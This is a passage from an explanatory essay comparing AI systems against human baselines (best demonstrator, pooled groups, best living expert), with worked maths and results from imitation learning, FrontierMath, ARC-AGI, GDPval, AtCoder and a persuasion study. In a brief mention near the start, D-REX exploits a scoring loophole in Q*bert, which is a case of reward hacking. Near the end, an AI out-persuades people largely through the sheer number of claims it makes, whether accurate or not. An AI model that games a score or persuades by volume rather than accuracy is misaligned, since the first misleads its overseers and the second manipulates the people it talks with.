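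The D-REX results are less impressive than they look for several reasons. The researchers deliberately used weak demonstrators. They also trained three copies of each player with different random seeds and reported the best, and the best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that allows nearly unlimited points, which the demonstrator was presumably not trying to teach.

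Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner of this type is certain to beat the average demonstration:

J* − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ)

Here J* is the best possible score, J(D) is the average score of the demonstrations, and ‖ε‖ is the largest error that the learned reward function makes in any situation. The term ε_Φ measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best possible. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a largest error of 0.01, the last term equals 2, so the demonstrations would have to fall short of the best possible score by more than 2 points plus ε_Φ. If a player can earn at most 1 point per step, the highest possible discounted total is 100. The closer a demonstrator is to perfect play, the more accurate the learned reward must be for the condition to hold. Meeting the condition guarantees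 that the learner outscores the demonstrations, but a learner may also do so without meeting it.

### Estimating who is good at what

In the five-person test, a weighted vote could beat the best demonstrator, but only with information about who was most accurate. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to estimate each person's expertise from the demonstrations, if the learner knows who produced each one.

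Their model treats each person's behaviour as a mixture of the best behaviour and random choice. If demonstrator i has expertise ρ in situation s, a number between 0 and 1, the probability of action a is

ρ · π*(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|

where π* is the best policy and |A| is the number of possible actions. Neither ρ nor π* is known, so the training adjusts both until together they give the recorded actions the highest probability. A demonstrator whose actions look random gets a low ρ and has less influence on the learned policy. Because ρ can depend on the situation, the model can follow one person in one part of a task and a different person in another.

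Beliaev and colleagues compared the learner directly with the best demonstrator in a simulated task with three stages, in which an agent had to unlock a door, cross a strip of lava and reach a goal. There were three software demonstrators, each an expert in one stage. In the other two stages they acted well with probability β and at random otherwise. The scores show how much the result depends on β:

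- With β = 0.01, the demonstrators averaged 0.40, the best of them scored 0.44, and the learner scored 0.70.
- With β = 0.2, these scores were 0.67, 0.76 and 0.86.
- With β = 0.5, they were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.86, so the learner beat the average demonstrator but not the best one.
- With β = 1, when every demonstrator was expert at everything, both the average and the best were 0.94, and the learner scored 0.89.

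The learner passed the test when the demonstrators had complementary weaknesses. When they were all good at everything, the learner had no complementary strengths to combine, and its imperfections left it slightly behind.

The same researchers also used recordings of six people operating a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Two operators were good, two fair and two poor. The method succeeded 72.7% of the time when it learned from only the two good operators and 78.0% when it learned from all six, so the weaker operators' recordings were still useful. A standard imitation method that ignores who produced each recording also reached 78.0% with all six. These comparisons are between algorithms, so they do not show whether the robot outperformed the best operator.

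The researchers also applied the method to king-and-pawn endgames from Lichess. They divided players rated between 1000 and 2000 into five groups and gave the model each player's group number without telling it which groups were stronger. The estimated expertise rose with the ratings, from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, although the top two groups were almost level. This suggests that a learner can identify the better demonstrators without an answer key. But the model assumes that people's mistakes are random. If most people share a mistake, the model may treat it as the best behaviour and give a low expertise estimate to the few who avoid it.

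### Better on every measure

A single score can hide a trade-off. A driver may arrive sooner by braking hard, and a passenger may care about both speed and comfort. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, therefore reserve the word "superhuman" for behaviour that is at least as good as a human demonstration on every measure of cost. If fₖ is the cost on measure k, the behaviour ξ has to satisfy

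fₖ(ξ) ≤ fₖ(ξ̃) for every k

where ξ̃ is the demonstration. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Its advantage is that it does not depend on how much weight anyone gives to each measure. Behaviour that passes has a total cost no higher than the demonstration's for any set of non-negative weights, even if every demonstrator cares about different things.

When there are many demonstrations, this can be a harder test than beating the best demonstrator. Suppose one driver takes 10 minutes with 8 hard stops, and another takes 14 minutes with 2. A system that takes 12 minutes with 4 hard stops might well suit most passengers better than either. But to be superhuman with respect to both drivers, it would have to take at most 10 minutes and make at most 2 hard stops, which may be impossible. In the slides for their conference talk, Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of superhuman policies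 shrinks as demonstrations are added and can become empty.

For this reason they also define a percentage. A system is 78% superhuman, for example, if it is at least as good on every measure as 78% of the demonstrations. Their training method penalises a system on each measure where it fails to beat a demonstration by a set margin, and the penalty grows with the shortfall. Demonstrations that the system already beats by that margin add no penalty, so the poor ones stop influencing what it learns. Older methods that try to match the average demonstration do worse when given bad examples.

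Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of people moving a computer cursor to a target. Their system was 78% superhuman, meaning it dominated all but 22% of the demonstrations. A standard method that infers a cost function from all the demonstrations was 50% superhuman, and 72% after the researchers removed poor recordings from its data.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to more complicated control tasks. It starts from the idea that people often settle for a result that is good enough for them, so a system should aim to be acceptable to each demonstrator. The researchers trained their system by reinforcement learning, using the shortfall from Ziebart's criterion as the signal. They also recorded non-experts landing a simulated spacecraft with a game controller. The system had no access to the true score, but the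 researchers gave it information beyond the demonstrations by choosing the measures of cost, such as speed and tilt.

Since they knew the true scores, it is possible to compare the main version of their system with both the average and the best of 100 demonstrations:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | System (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 76 | 194 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 112 | 284 | 268 |
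| Hopper | 939 | 3,441 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 680 | 1,483 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 968 | 4,293 | 1,688 |
| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | 193 |

The system beat the average demonstration in all six tasks and the best demonstration in two. In the task with human players, every other method the researchers tried scored below the average demonstration. The system scored 193, between the players' average of 173 and their best landing of 303. The best player's average must also lie between 173 and 303, but the paper does not report scores for each player, so readers cannot tell whether the system beat the best demonstrator.

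Shah and colleagues also report how often each system dominated a demonstration, meaning it was at least as good on every measure, compared with how often one demonstration dominated another. High scores and frequent dominance did not always go together. On Cartpole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the older method T-REX scored 199, more than the best demonstration, but it moved the cart around so much that it almost never dominated one. On Hopper, another method dominated demonstrations 6.4 times as often as a random demonstration did, yet its score of 601 was below the demonstrations' average. If the measures of cost do not capture what the score rewards, a system can be superhuman by Ziebart's definition and still perform worse than the average demonstrator.

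### How the baseline rises with the number of people

The average score of a group does not depend on its size, but the expected score of its best member does. Suppose that people's skills follow a bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations above the mean. The expected skill of the best of N people is

E(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the proportion of people below x. The formula adds up every possible value x of the top score, weighted by the chance that one of the N people is at x and the other N − 1 are below. It gives about 1.5 for 10 people, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

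On a test where the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the best of 10 people would be expected to score about 72%, the best of 100 about 80%, and the best of 1,000 about 86%. A system that scored 75% would beat the best demonstrator if the developers had collected data from 10 people, but not if they had collected it from 100. More demonstrators may also improve the system, but not necessarily as fast as they raise the baseline.

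Group size matters in published comparisons too. In Koivisto and Grassini's creativity study, the top person was the best of 256 and the top chatbot session was the best of 33. If the people and the chatbots had been equally good and equally variable, the top person would be expected to score about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top chatbot session about 2.1. The top person's narrow lead on the study's second measure could therefore have come from group size alone.

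Real scores do not always follow a bell curve. Among the human recordings of the lunar lander, the best landing was only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, probably because a perfect landing earns little more than a good one while a crash loses many points. The best demonstration in this case is easier to reach than it would be if scores followed the formula.

In the chess experiment, the rating cap keeps the baseline from rising above 1000, however many players are included. It also brings the average demonstrator closer to the best one. Suppose ratings on the site followed a bell curve with a mean of 1500 and a standard deviation of 350. Players below 1000 would then average about 840, only 160 points below the best. In a group of 1,000 players with no cap, the best would be expected to lead the average by more than 1,100 points. Passing the test with capped data is therefore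 considerably easier than passing it with everybody's games. A higher cap widens the gap. With the same invented figures, players below 1500 would average about 1220, 280 points below their best. This wider gap might have contributed to the third model's failure.

### The top scorer on a noisy test

So far we have assumed that the best person's skill is known exactly. In practice, researchers usually give people one test and take the highest score as the baseline. Any test score reflects both skill and luck, such as which questions came up, and the top scorer has usually been both skilled and lucky.

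Suppose that skill and luck vary equally, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that 100 people take the test. Their scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the expected top score is 2.5 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Skill accounts for half of the variance in scores, so the best estimate of anyone's skill is half their score. The top scorer's expected skill is therefore about 1.8, half the top score. The top scorer is often not the most skilled person in the group, whose expected skill is 2.5.

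On the test with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation in skill of 8 points, the top score among 100 people would be about 88%. The person who got it would be expected to score about 74% on another test of the same type. The most skilled person would average about 80%. A system that reliably scored 77% would be well below the published top score, above the top scorer's expected score on a second test, and slightly below the best demonstrator's average.

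The size of the error depends on the length of the test. Someone who gets 60% of questions right on average will vary by about 8 points on a test of 38 questions, so skill and luck contribute equally in this example. On a test ten times as long, the variation is about 2.5 points, and the top scorer's expected skill rises from 74% to about 79%, close to that of the most skilled person. If a longer test is not practical, researchers can choose the top scorer on half of the questions and measure that person on the other half. This removes the luck of selection from the score, although the person chosen may still not be the most skilled.

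## The best answer anyone in the group gives

The pooled baseline counts a question as solved if any member of the group solves it. Let sᵢ(x) be 1 if person i solves question x and 0 if not, and let E again stand for the average over questions. The best member's score and the pooled score are then

best member = maxᵢ E[sᵢ(x)]

pooled = E[maxᵢ sᵢ(x)]

The pooled score averages the group's best result on each question, so it is never lower than the best individual's score, and in most groups it is higher. For example, if two people each solve half of a test, their pooled score is 50% when they solve the same half and 100% when they solve opposite halves.

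### The super-strong test

For questions with numerical answers, this baseline corresponds to the last of Cunningham's four senses of "superhuman", which he calls super-strong. With a for the correct answer, c for the computer's and hᵢ for person i's, the computer passes if

E[(a − c)²] ≤ E[minᵢ (a − hᵢ)²]

The computer's error has to be no larger than the error of whoever came closest on each question. (Cunningham's own formula takes the minimum before squaring, which read literally would select the highest guess, but he labels the quantity "error of best human by question".)

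The closest individual answer to a question is usually better than the group's average, although the average can beat every individual answer, as the average guess of 105 did earlier. If three people's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on the truth with a variance of 1, the average guess has an expected squared error of 0.33 and the closest guess about 0.19. With 100 people, the figures are 0.01 and about 0.0003.

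Cunningham argues that reducing noise and combining expertise are not enough for an imitator to pass this test, and that it would need interpolation, better priors or people's tacit knowledge. The reason is clearest for questions with a right and a wrong answer. A model that copies the best specialist on each question can tie with the pooled baseline but not beat it. A majority vote can only choose an answer that somebody gave, so neither method helps if everyone in the group is wrong.

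This assumes that each person has one settled answer to each question, so random slips are an exception. With only one demonstrator, the pooled score is that person's own score, and an imitator can beat it through noise reduction alone, by sampling at a low temperature. But if five people are each right 70% of the time and slip independently, their pooled score is 99.8%, which leaves an imitator almost no room to beat it this way.

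### A question that neither person can answer

Cunningham shows how interpolation can do better with a small model in which the answer to a question is a sum of separate effects. His version uses abstract numbers, but an ice-cream stall will serve. Suppose its daily profit, in hundreds of dollars, is

profit = w₁ + w₂ · weather + w₃ · day

where weather is +1 for sun and −1 for rain, and day is +1 for a weekend and −1 for a weekday. The true values are w₁ = 10, w₂ = 3 and w₃ = 5, but nobody knows them. One employee has worked only at weekends, in sun and rain. The other has worked only in the sun, on weekends and weekdays.

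| Day | Who has seen it | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny weekend | Both | 18 |
| Rainy weekend | First employee | 12 |
| Sunny weekday | Second employee | 8 |
| Rainy weekday | Neither | 2 |

The first employee can work out that w₂ is 3, because rain lowers the profit from 18 to 12. She also knows that w₁ and w₃ add up to 15, but not how to divide it between them. In Cunningham's model people start with no reason to favour either, so she splits it evenly and predicts 7.5 − 3 − 7.5 = −3 for a rainy weekday. The second employee knows that w₃ is 5 and that w₁ and w₂ add up to 13, so he predicts 6.5 − 6.5 − 5 = −5. Both predict a loss, but the stall makes $200 on a rainy weekday.

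A model trained on both employees' records has all three observations and can work out all three values. Its prediction is 12 + 8 − 18 = 2, which is correct. The average of the two employees' predictions is −4, further from the truth than the first employee's prediction alone. The model passes the super-strong test here because it combines the employees' observations rather than their predictions.

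For this to work, the employees must write down only what they observed. Cunningham conjectures that if they also recorded guesses about days they had never worked, the model would learn the average of their beliefs. It would then predict −4 for a rainy weekday and do worse than the first employee on rainy weekends, which she knows well. The effects must also add up the way the model assumes. If rain hardly mattered on weekdays, because few customers came anyway, the prediction of 2 would be wrong.

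When he wrote, Cunningham had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could. One of his two nearest candidates was translation between two languages when nobody speaks both, though he knew of no explicit confirmation that a model could do this. The other was GPT-3's competence in Catalan. Only about 0.02% of that model's training text was in Catalan, so it could presumably answer questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could.

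### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured a pooled baseline on FrontierMath, its own benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. About forty people came to a competition at MIT. Some were exceptional undergraduates, and others were experts who had or were working towards a graduate degree in their field. The organisers split them into eight teams of four or five and gave each team 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside the team.

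Seven problems were general enough for a strong undergraduate to attempt. The other sixteen were research-level problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the experts taking part. The organisers wanted to compare reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, where they thought AI systems were already far ahead. The model was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium setting, then the state of the art on the benchmark.

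| | 23 competition problems | Reweighted to the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% |
| All eight teams pooled | about 35% | 52% |

The model solved five problems, and the teams generally solved between three and six. It beat the average team, lost to at least one team, and fell three short of the pooled score of eight, which counts every problem that at least one team solved. Those eight included all five of the model's problems, so on this test it added nothing to what the teams had solved.

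The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. Pooling corrects for this by counting a question as solved even if only the team with the right specialist solved it. Epoch judged that the fairest human baseline for the competition was between the average and pooled scores, at about 20–30%. On the eight problems that need no more than undergraduate background, the model and the average team both scored around 50%, and the pooled score was 75%.

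The last column of the table is meant to adjust for difficulty. Research-level problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full benchmark, so the organisers scored each of three difficulty tiers separately and weighted each score by that tier's share of the benchmark. The middle tier had a weight of 40% but only three problems in the competition, so each of those problems was worth about 13 points.

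The method overestimates o4-mini-medium's score, giving about 37% when the model scored 19% in Epoch's test on the whole benchmark. This may be because the competition's easier problems were easy even for their tiers. If the method inflated the human scores in the same proportion, the true figures would be about 15% for the average team and 27% for the pool. Nobody knows whether it did, so Epoch's suggested human baseline of 30–50% for the full benchmark is very uncertain.

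These figures are out of date. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. In the three tiers from which the competition had drawn, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The human scores come from the uncorrected problems, and some of the 23 may have been faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a further 43 problems, harder than any the teams attempted. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 97.6% on that set and its predecessor 83.0%. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to part of it. Even so, a model that solves nearly all of the hardest tier would almost certainly exceed the pooled score of forty people working for an afternoon. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* sets a harder standard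 with 68 open problems, on which the pooled score of all mathematicians is zero by definition and GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

### Eight attempts against one

Epoch AI itself pointed out a weakness in the 35% figure. The humans got credit for a problem if any of eight teams solved it, while the model had one attempt. A system's pass@N is the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts, so the comparison was between something like a human pass@8 and a model's pass@1.

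Later in the year, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers to measure how much extra attempts help a model (*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025).

| Runs | Solved at least once | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 |

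GPT-5 solved 45% more problems in eight runs than in one. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch estimated that the total would level off below 50%. As a check, Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten problems it had never solved, without success. GPT-5 mostly solved the same problems in every run. If all the problems had been equally hard and the runs independent, eight runs with a 29% success rate would have solved about 94% of them.

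Pooling the eight human teams raised their score from 19% to 35%, an increase of over 80%. This increase and GPT-5's come from different sets of problems, but a larger one for people is to be expected, because eight teams contain different specialists while eight runs of a model all start with the same knowledge. If o4-mini had gained as much from eight attempts as GPT-5 did, its score on the competition problems would have risen from 22% to about 32%, within one problem of the teams' pooled score. Most of the gap between o4-mini and the pooled teams may therefore have come from the number of attempts.

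Using different models also matters more than repeating runs of one model. Together, the 127 runs Epoch had from many models solved 57% of the problems. GPT-5's 32 runs contributed only one problem that no other run solved. ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs contributed fourteen, and it was the only system in the collection that could search the web.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems on the harder fourth tier in each of two runs. Both runs scored 13%, but each solved two problems that the other missed, so together they solved eight. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, a later model, reached 38% on the same tier over ten further runs.

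The simplest way to equalise attempts is to compare like with like, either the average team with a single run or eight pooled teams with eight pooled runs. One can also calculate everything in between. Suppose that n teams tried a question and m of them solved it. The chance that a random selection of k teams contains at least one that solved it is

1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k teams from n. The average of this over all questions is the expected pooled score of k teams. For a question that two of eight teams solved, it is 25% for one team, 46% for two, 79% for four and 100% for eight. The same formula works for a model's runs, with n as the number of runs. Researchers can then compare people and model at every value of k.

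Even when the number of attempts is equal, the attempts differ in other ways, and the human teams would probably have solved more with more time. The formula also doesn't separate the benefit of having the right specialist from the benefit of having another try. To isolate the specialist's contribution, the organisers could choose one team for each question in advance, based on its members' fields, and count only that team's answer. Most important, both pooled scores depend on the assumption that someone can tell which answer is right. Epoch advises anyone who wants to use a model on problems of this type to look at the single-run score.

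### Puzzles that every group can solve

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids and the outputs that an unstated rule produces from them, and the solver has to draw the correct output for a new input. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, wants tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so its claims depend heavily on how it measures human performance.

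The group can be as small as two people, as it was for the first version of ARC-AGI. The two scored 97% and 98% on its private tasks, and together they solved all of them, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report.

Results from two strong solvers reveal little about how people in general perform. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, recruited 946 people online for the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each person received five tasks, and about ten people worked on each task.

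| Attempts per person | Average success rate | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Two more attempts raised the average by about 16 points, while pooling about ten people with one attempt each raised it by 48. Nobody saw more than five of the 400 tasks, so the study has no score on the whole test for any individual, including the best one. The average is also uncertain because about a quarter of the participants left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues put it between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how those participants would have done on their remaining tasks.

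Programs can benefit from pooling too. In a 2020 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but together the entries solved 49%, mostly by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, concluded that nearly half of the tasks might be solvable by brute force. For the second version of the benchmark, the foundation removed the tasks those entries had solved.

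When ARC-AGI-2 launched, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the average test-taker scored 60% and a "human panel" scored 100%, meaning that at least two people solved each task within two attempts. The same table lists 64.2% and 98% for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize says all these scores allow two attempts, but 64.2% matches the three-attempt figure from LeGris and colleagues. Their two-attempt figure is 60.2%, almost the same as the average for ARC-AGI-2.

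The score of 100% follows from the way Chollet and colleagues chose the tasks. They tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions and paid them $115–150 to attend, plus $5 for each correct task. Between two and ten people attempted each task. A candidate task was kept only if at least two of them solved some or all of it within two attempts, so the evaluation sets leave out the tasks that the testers couldn't solve. ARC Prize set those aside as "a collection of very difficult ARC-AGI tasks" for a possible harder benchmark. If the designers had kept them, the panel's score would have been below 100%.

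The 100% establishes that every task has a solution that people without special training can find, which was the purpose of the filter. It isn't evidence that any one person could solve them all. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is still a 26% chance that two or more of ten testers will solve it, so some tasks that hard probably passed the filter. Averages over people's attempts are lower and vary with the method. In the final selection, people completed 66% of all attempts at individual test grids, or 75% when each task counts equally.

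In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-2, 35 points above the average test-taker and five points below the panel. The panel's score is already the maximum, so a system can at most tie it.

The foundation moved away from this type of baseline in the third version, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. A player's score depends on how few actions it needs on each level. The original baseline was the second-best human on each level. Like the pooled baseline, this used a different person each time, and it favored lucky ones. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blind, and that choice determined whether they could still reach the minimum number of actions. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player on each level. A score of 100% now means playing at least as efficiently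 as a typical human, which is a much lower standard than the best play in the group.

### Where guessing is easy

A pooled score counts every lucky guess as a solution. If n people know nothing and each guesses correctly with probability g, their expected pooled score is

1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

| Chance of a lucky guess | 5 people | 10 people | 40 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96.9% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
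| 1 in 4 | 76.3% | 94.4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 98.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

Ten people guessing at random on a four-option test have an expected pooled score of 94.4%, so knowledge could add less than six points. With forty people, the baseline measures only the size of the group. Requiring two solvers, as the ARC tests do, would not fix this, because at least two of ten people guessing on a four-option question will be right 76% of the time.

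Epoch AI therefore limits its reasoning about repeated runs to benchmarks on which random guessing scores about zero. FrontierMath qualifies because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. ARC-AGI comes close, since even a 3 × 3 grid with ten colours allows a billion answers. But people guess between two or three plausible rules, not among all possible grids, and the ARC Prize Foundation allows two attempts because some tasks are ambiguous about which rule is intended.

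For multiple-choice tests, researchers can ask for written answers instead, or ask each person the same question in several forms and count it as solved only if that person gets every form right. With four options and three forms, a guesser succeeds one time in 64, and the pooled score of ten guessers falls from 94% to about 15%. Researchers should test the model the same way, because ten random guesses from it would also score 94% on the original test.

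## The best living expert

The best living expert is the person who can now do a task best, whether or not their work is in the training data. This person is sometimes also the best demonstrator, but can be far more skilled. One of the chess models described earlier learned only from players rated up to 1000 and surpassed them, reaching about 1500. A player rated 2800 on the same scale would still score more than 99.9% against it.

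Even when the training data include work by the strongest people, that work may show only part of what they can do. A mathematician usually publishes the finished proof and leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for abandoning them. A model trained to imitate published proofs therefore gets examples of good proofs but much less information about how people find them.

The best living expert can also be easier to beat than the best person the model learned from. A model trained on English drama learned from Shakespeare, and perhaps nobody alive writes plays as well as he did.

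In most fields nobody knows who the best living expert is, so researchers test stand-ins, such as experienced professionals or competition winners. Mathematical Olympiad medalists, whose results AI systems have matched, are weak stand-ins because they are school pupils rather than working mathematicians.

### Trained writers imitating an author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared models with 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, who were neither the demonstrators nor the best in their field. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The 50 authors included the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux. For each passage, the writers received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the style, and an outline of a passage the author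 had written. They earned $75 per passage and had no time limit.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works, leaving out the passages used in the test. The MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public then compared passages without knowing who or what had written them. They chose the AI's passage over the trained writer's this often:

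| Model | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | MFA-trained | 29% | 27% |
| Instructions only | General public | 51% | 57% |
| Trained on the author's books | MFA-trained | 74% | 58% |
| Trained on the author's books | General public | 80% | 70% |

(The paper gives odds ratios for the models that had only instructions, and the first two rows convert them to percentages.)

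The extra training, which was also imitation, reversed the expert readers' verdict. The researchers attribute much of the change to the removal of clichés and other habits typical of AI prose. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and 3% of those from models trained on an author's books.

The author was the only demonstrator in that last stage of training, and so was both the average demonstrator and the best one. But readers never judged whether the AI wrote better than the author. The author's original passage appeared only in the comparisons of style, as the reference that both imitations had to resemble. The study shows that a model trained on an author's books could beat a trained writer's imitation of that author, which is a much lower standard than the author's own prose. The model had also processed all of the author's books,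 while the writers may have read only 20 excerpts.

### The typical professional

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares models with professionals doing their ordinary work. The professionals came from 44 occupations and had at least four years' experience, with an average of 14. They turned pieces of their own work into tasks, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. A task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then ranked the human's and the models' products without being told which was which.

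In October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best of the seven models tested. Graders rated 47.6% of its products on 220 tasks as good as or better than the professional's. Several generations of models have followed, so this was the state of the art a year ago.

The measure also slightly favors the models because it counts ties as wins. If graders called 10% of comparisons ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 45% and tie 10%, so it would score 55%. A score of 47.6% would then be 7.4 points below parity, rather than 2.4.

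Since each model competes with one professional's product per task, the baseline is a typical experienced worker. The method could not easily identify a system as good as the best in the occupation, because two human graders agreed on the better product only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that graders are equally reliable on every task, 71% agreement means that each picks the better product about 82% of the time. A professional whose work was always better than everyone else's would then win only about 82% of comparisons.

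The graders could sometimes guess which product came from an AI model. Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that their tasks come with full instructions, whereas much of a professional's work is finding out what the task is. When they gave a model less context, its performance fell.

### Programming champions

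The AtCoder World Tour Finals, held in Tokyo, bring together a small group of the world's strongest competitive programmers. In the heuristic division, contestants write a program for a problem too hard to solve exactly, and the best approximate solution wins. In the algorithm division, they must find efficient exact solutions to mathematical problems.

In 2025 an OpenAI model competed in the AtCoder heuristic final, working alone for ten hours under the same rules as the human finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) puts his lead at about 9.5%. The model beat the other 11 finalists, so it surpassed most of the best people in the field but not the best one on the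 day.

The 2026 finals reversed this result. The organisers chose a heuristic problem they thought would favour people, but OpenAI's system won by a wide margin, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. A day later, the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

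The system also beat the finalists as a group. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points, or 8,300 in total. The best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). The only way to reach that score is to solve both 900-point problems and one 2,500-point problem. No human solved the other two, so the pooled score of all 12 finalists was also 4,300, about half of the system's.

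A system exactly as good as each of 12 finalists would come first by luck in about one contest in 13, and would win both of two separate contests about once in 169 tries. The system's two wins by large margins in 2026 are therefore strong evidence that it was better than the finalists.

An earlier victory is much weaker evidence because many people were better than the winning agent on average. In December 2025 an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 human participants, using about $1,300 of computing. But CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) notes that the agent's overall rating would put it about 66th among active users, and that it had finished between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests.

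### Persuasion against debate champions

Persuasion has no world ranking, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested several groups of people who might be unusually good at it in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured how much more these ratings changed than those of participants who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

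The weakest baseline was a sample of the public recruited online. For a stronger baseline, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

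| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI beat every group. Tournament winners with no professional training were only about a point behind the debaters, so a debating title may be a poor guide to who persuades strangers best.

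Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Their average shift rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and the AI in the same study was still 4.1 points ahead.

An individual could be better than the AI even if the group's average was not, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The researchers had adjusted each estimate towards the group's average to allow for luck. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to be significantly better than the AI, but about 16 would appear so by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. The researchers estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new person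 from any of these groups would beat the AI. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, whom they did not test, might do better.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers held it to human length and speed, and it tied exactly with the coached debaters. Without these limits, it wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its lead seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 without the limits and 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

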